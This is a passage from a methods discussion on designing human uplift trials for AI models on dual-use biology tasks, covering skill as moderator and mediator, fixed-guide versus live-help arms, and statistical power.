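The upgrade is the same in both rows, but its effect is eight times as large for the technician. In the terms used for plans and execution, each gain is a controlled direct effect with the user's manual skill held at a different level. A trial that includes only novices can therefore find almost no uplift from a model that would greatly help someone with laboratory training.

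*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) removes manual skill as a factor by using tasks that people do on a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding and agentic tasks, usually one each. This range of tasks helps show where novices benefit, but the two groups did different types of task, so a larger uplift on one type could come from the tasks or from the people. Because most people in the larger group did only one task, the results also can't separate a participant's skill from the difficulty of the task.

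#### Separating knowledge from troubleshooting

Neither design separates the knowledge a model supplies from its help when something goes wrong, since participants with AI access can use it for both. Researchers could add a third group that receives a fixed guide written by the model but can't ask it questions. The difference in outcomes between this group and the group without AI would be the effect of the written knowledge and plan, and the difference between this group and the group with full access would be the effect of being able to ask questions, which includes troubleshooting.

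Persuasion researchers have already compared single messages with conversations. In the 2025 political experiments, a fixed message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. For conspiracy beliefs, a single message tailored to the participant had 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Laboratory work may depend more on conversation, because a novice can't tell in advance which step will fail.

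A guide is a document, like a plan, so researchers could swap guides between two models to explain a rise from one to the other. Four groups would each get a different combination of the old or new model's guide and the old or new model's live help. This would produce the four success rates needed to divide the gain between the guide and the live help. The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. With 100 people in each group and success rates near 10%, the standard error of the interaction would be about 6 percentage points, more than half the success rate. Counting the steps each person completes would give more precision, provided the count includes everyone and not only those who reached the later steps.

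The user's skill needs different treatment because it can be both a background characteristic and a mediator. Researchers can measure it before the trial and compare uplift among people with different levels of experience. But over several weeks, users may also learn from the model, so part of its effect may come from skills they keep. Researchers could test for this by giving everyone a new task without the AI at the end. If people who had used the newer model did better than people who had used the older one, they would have kept some of the gain as their own skill.
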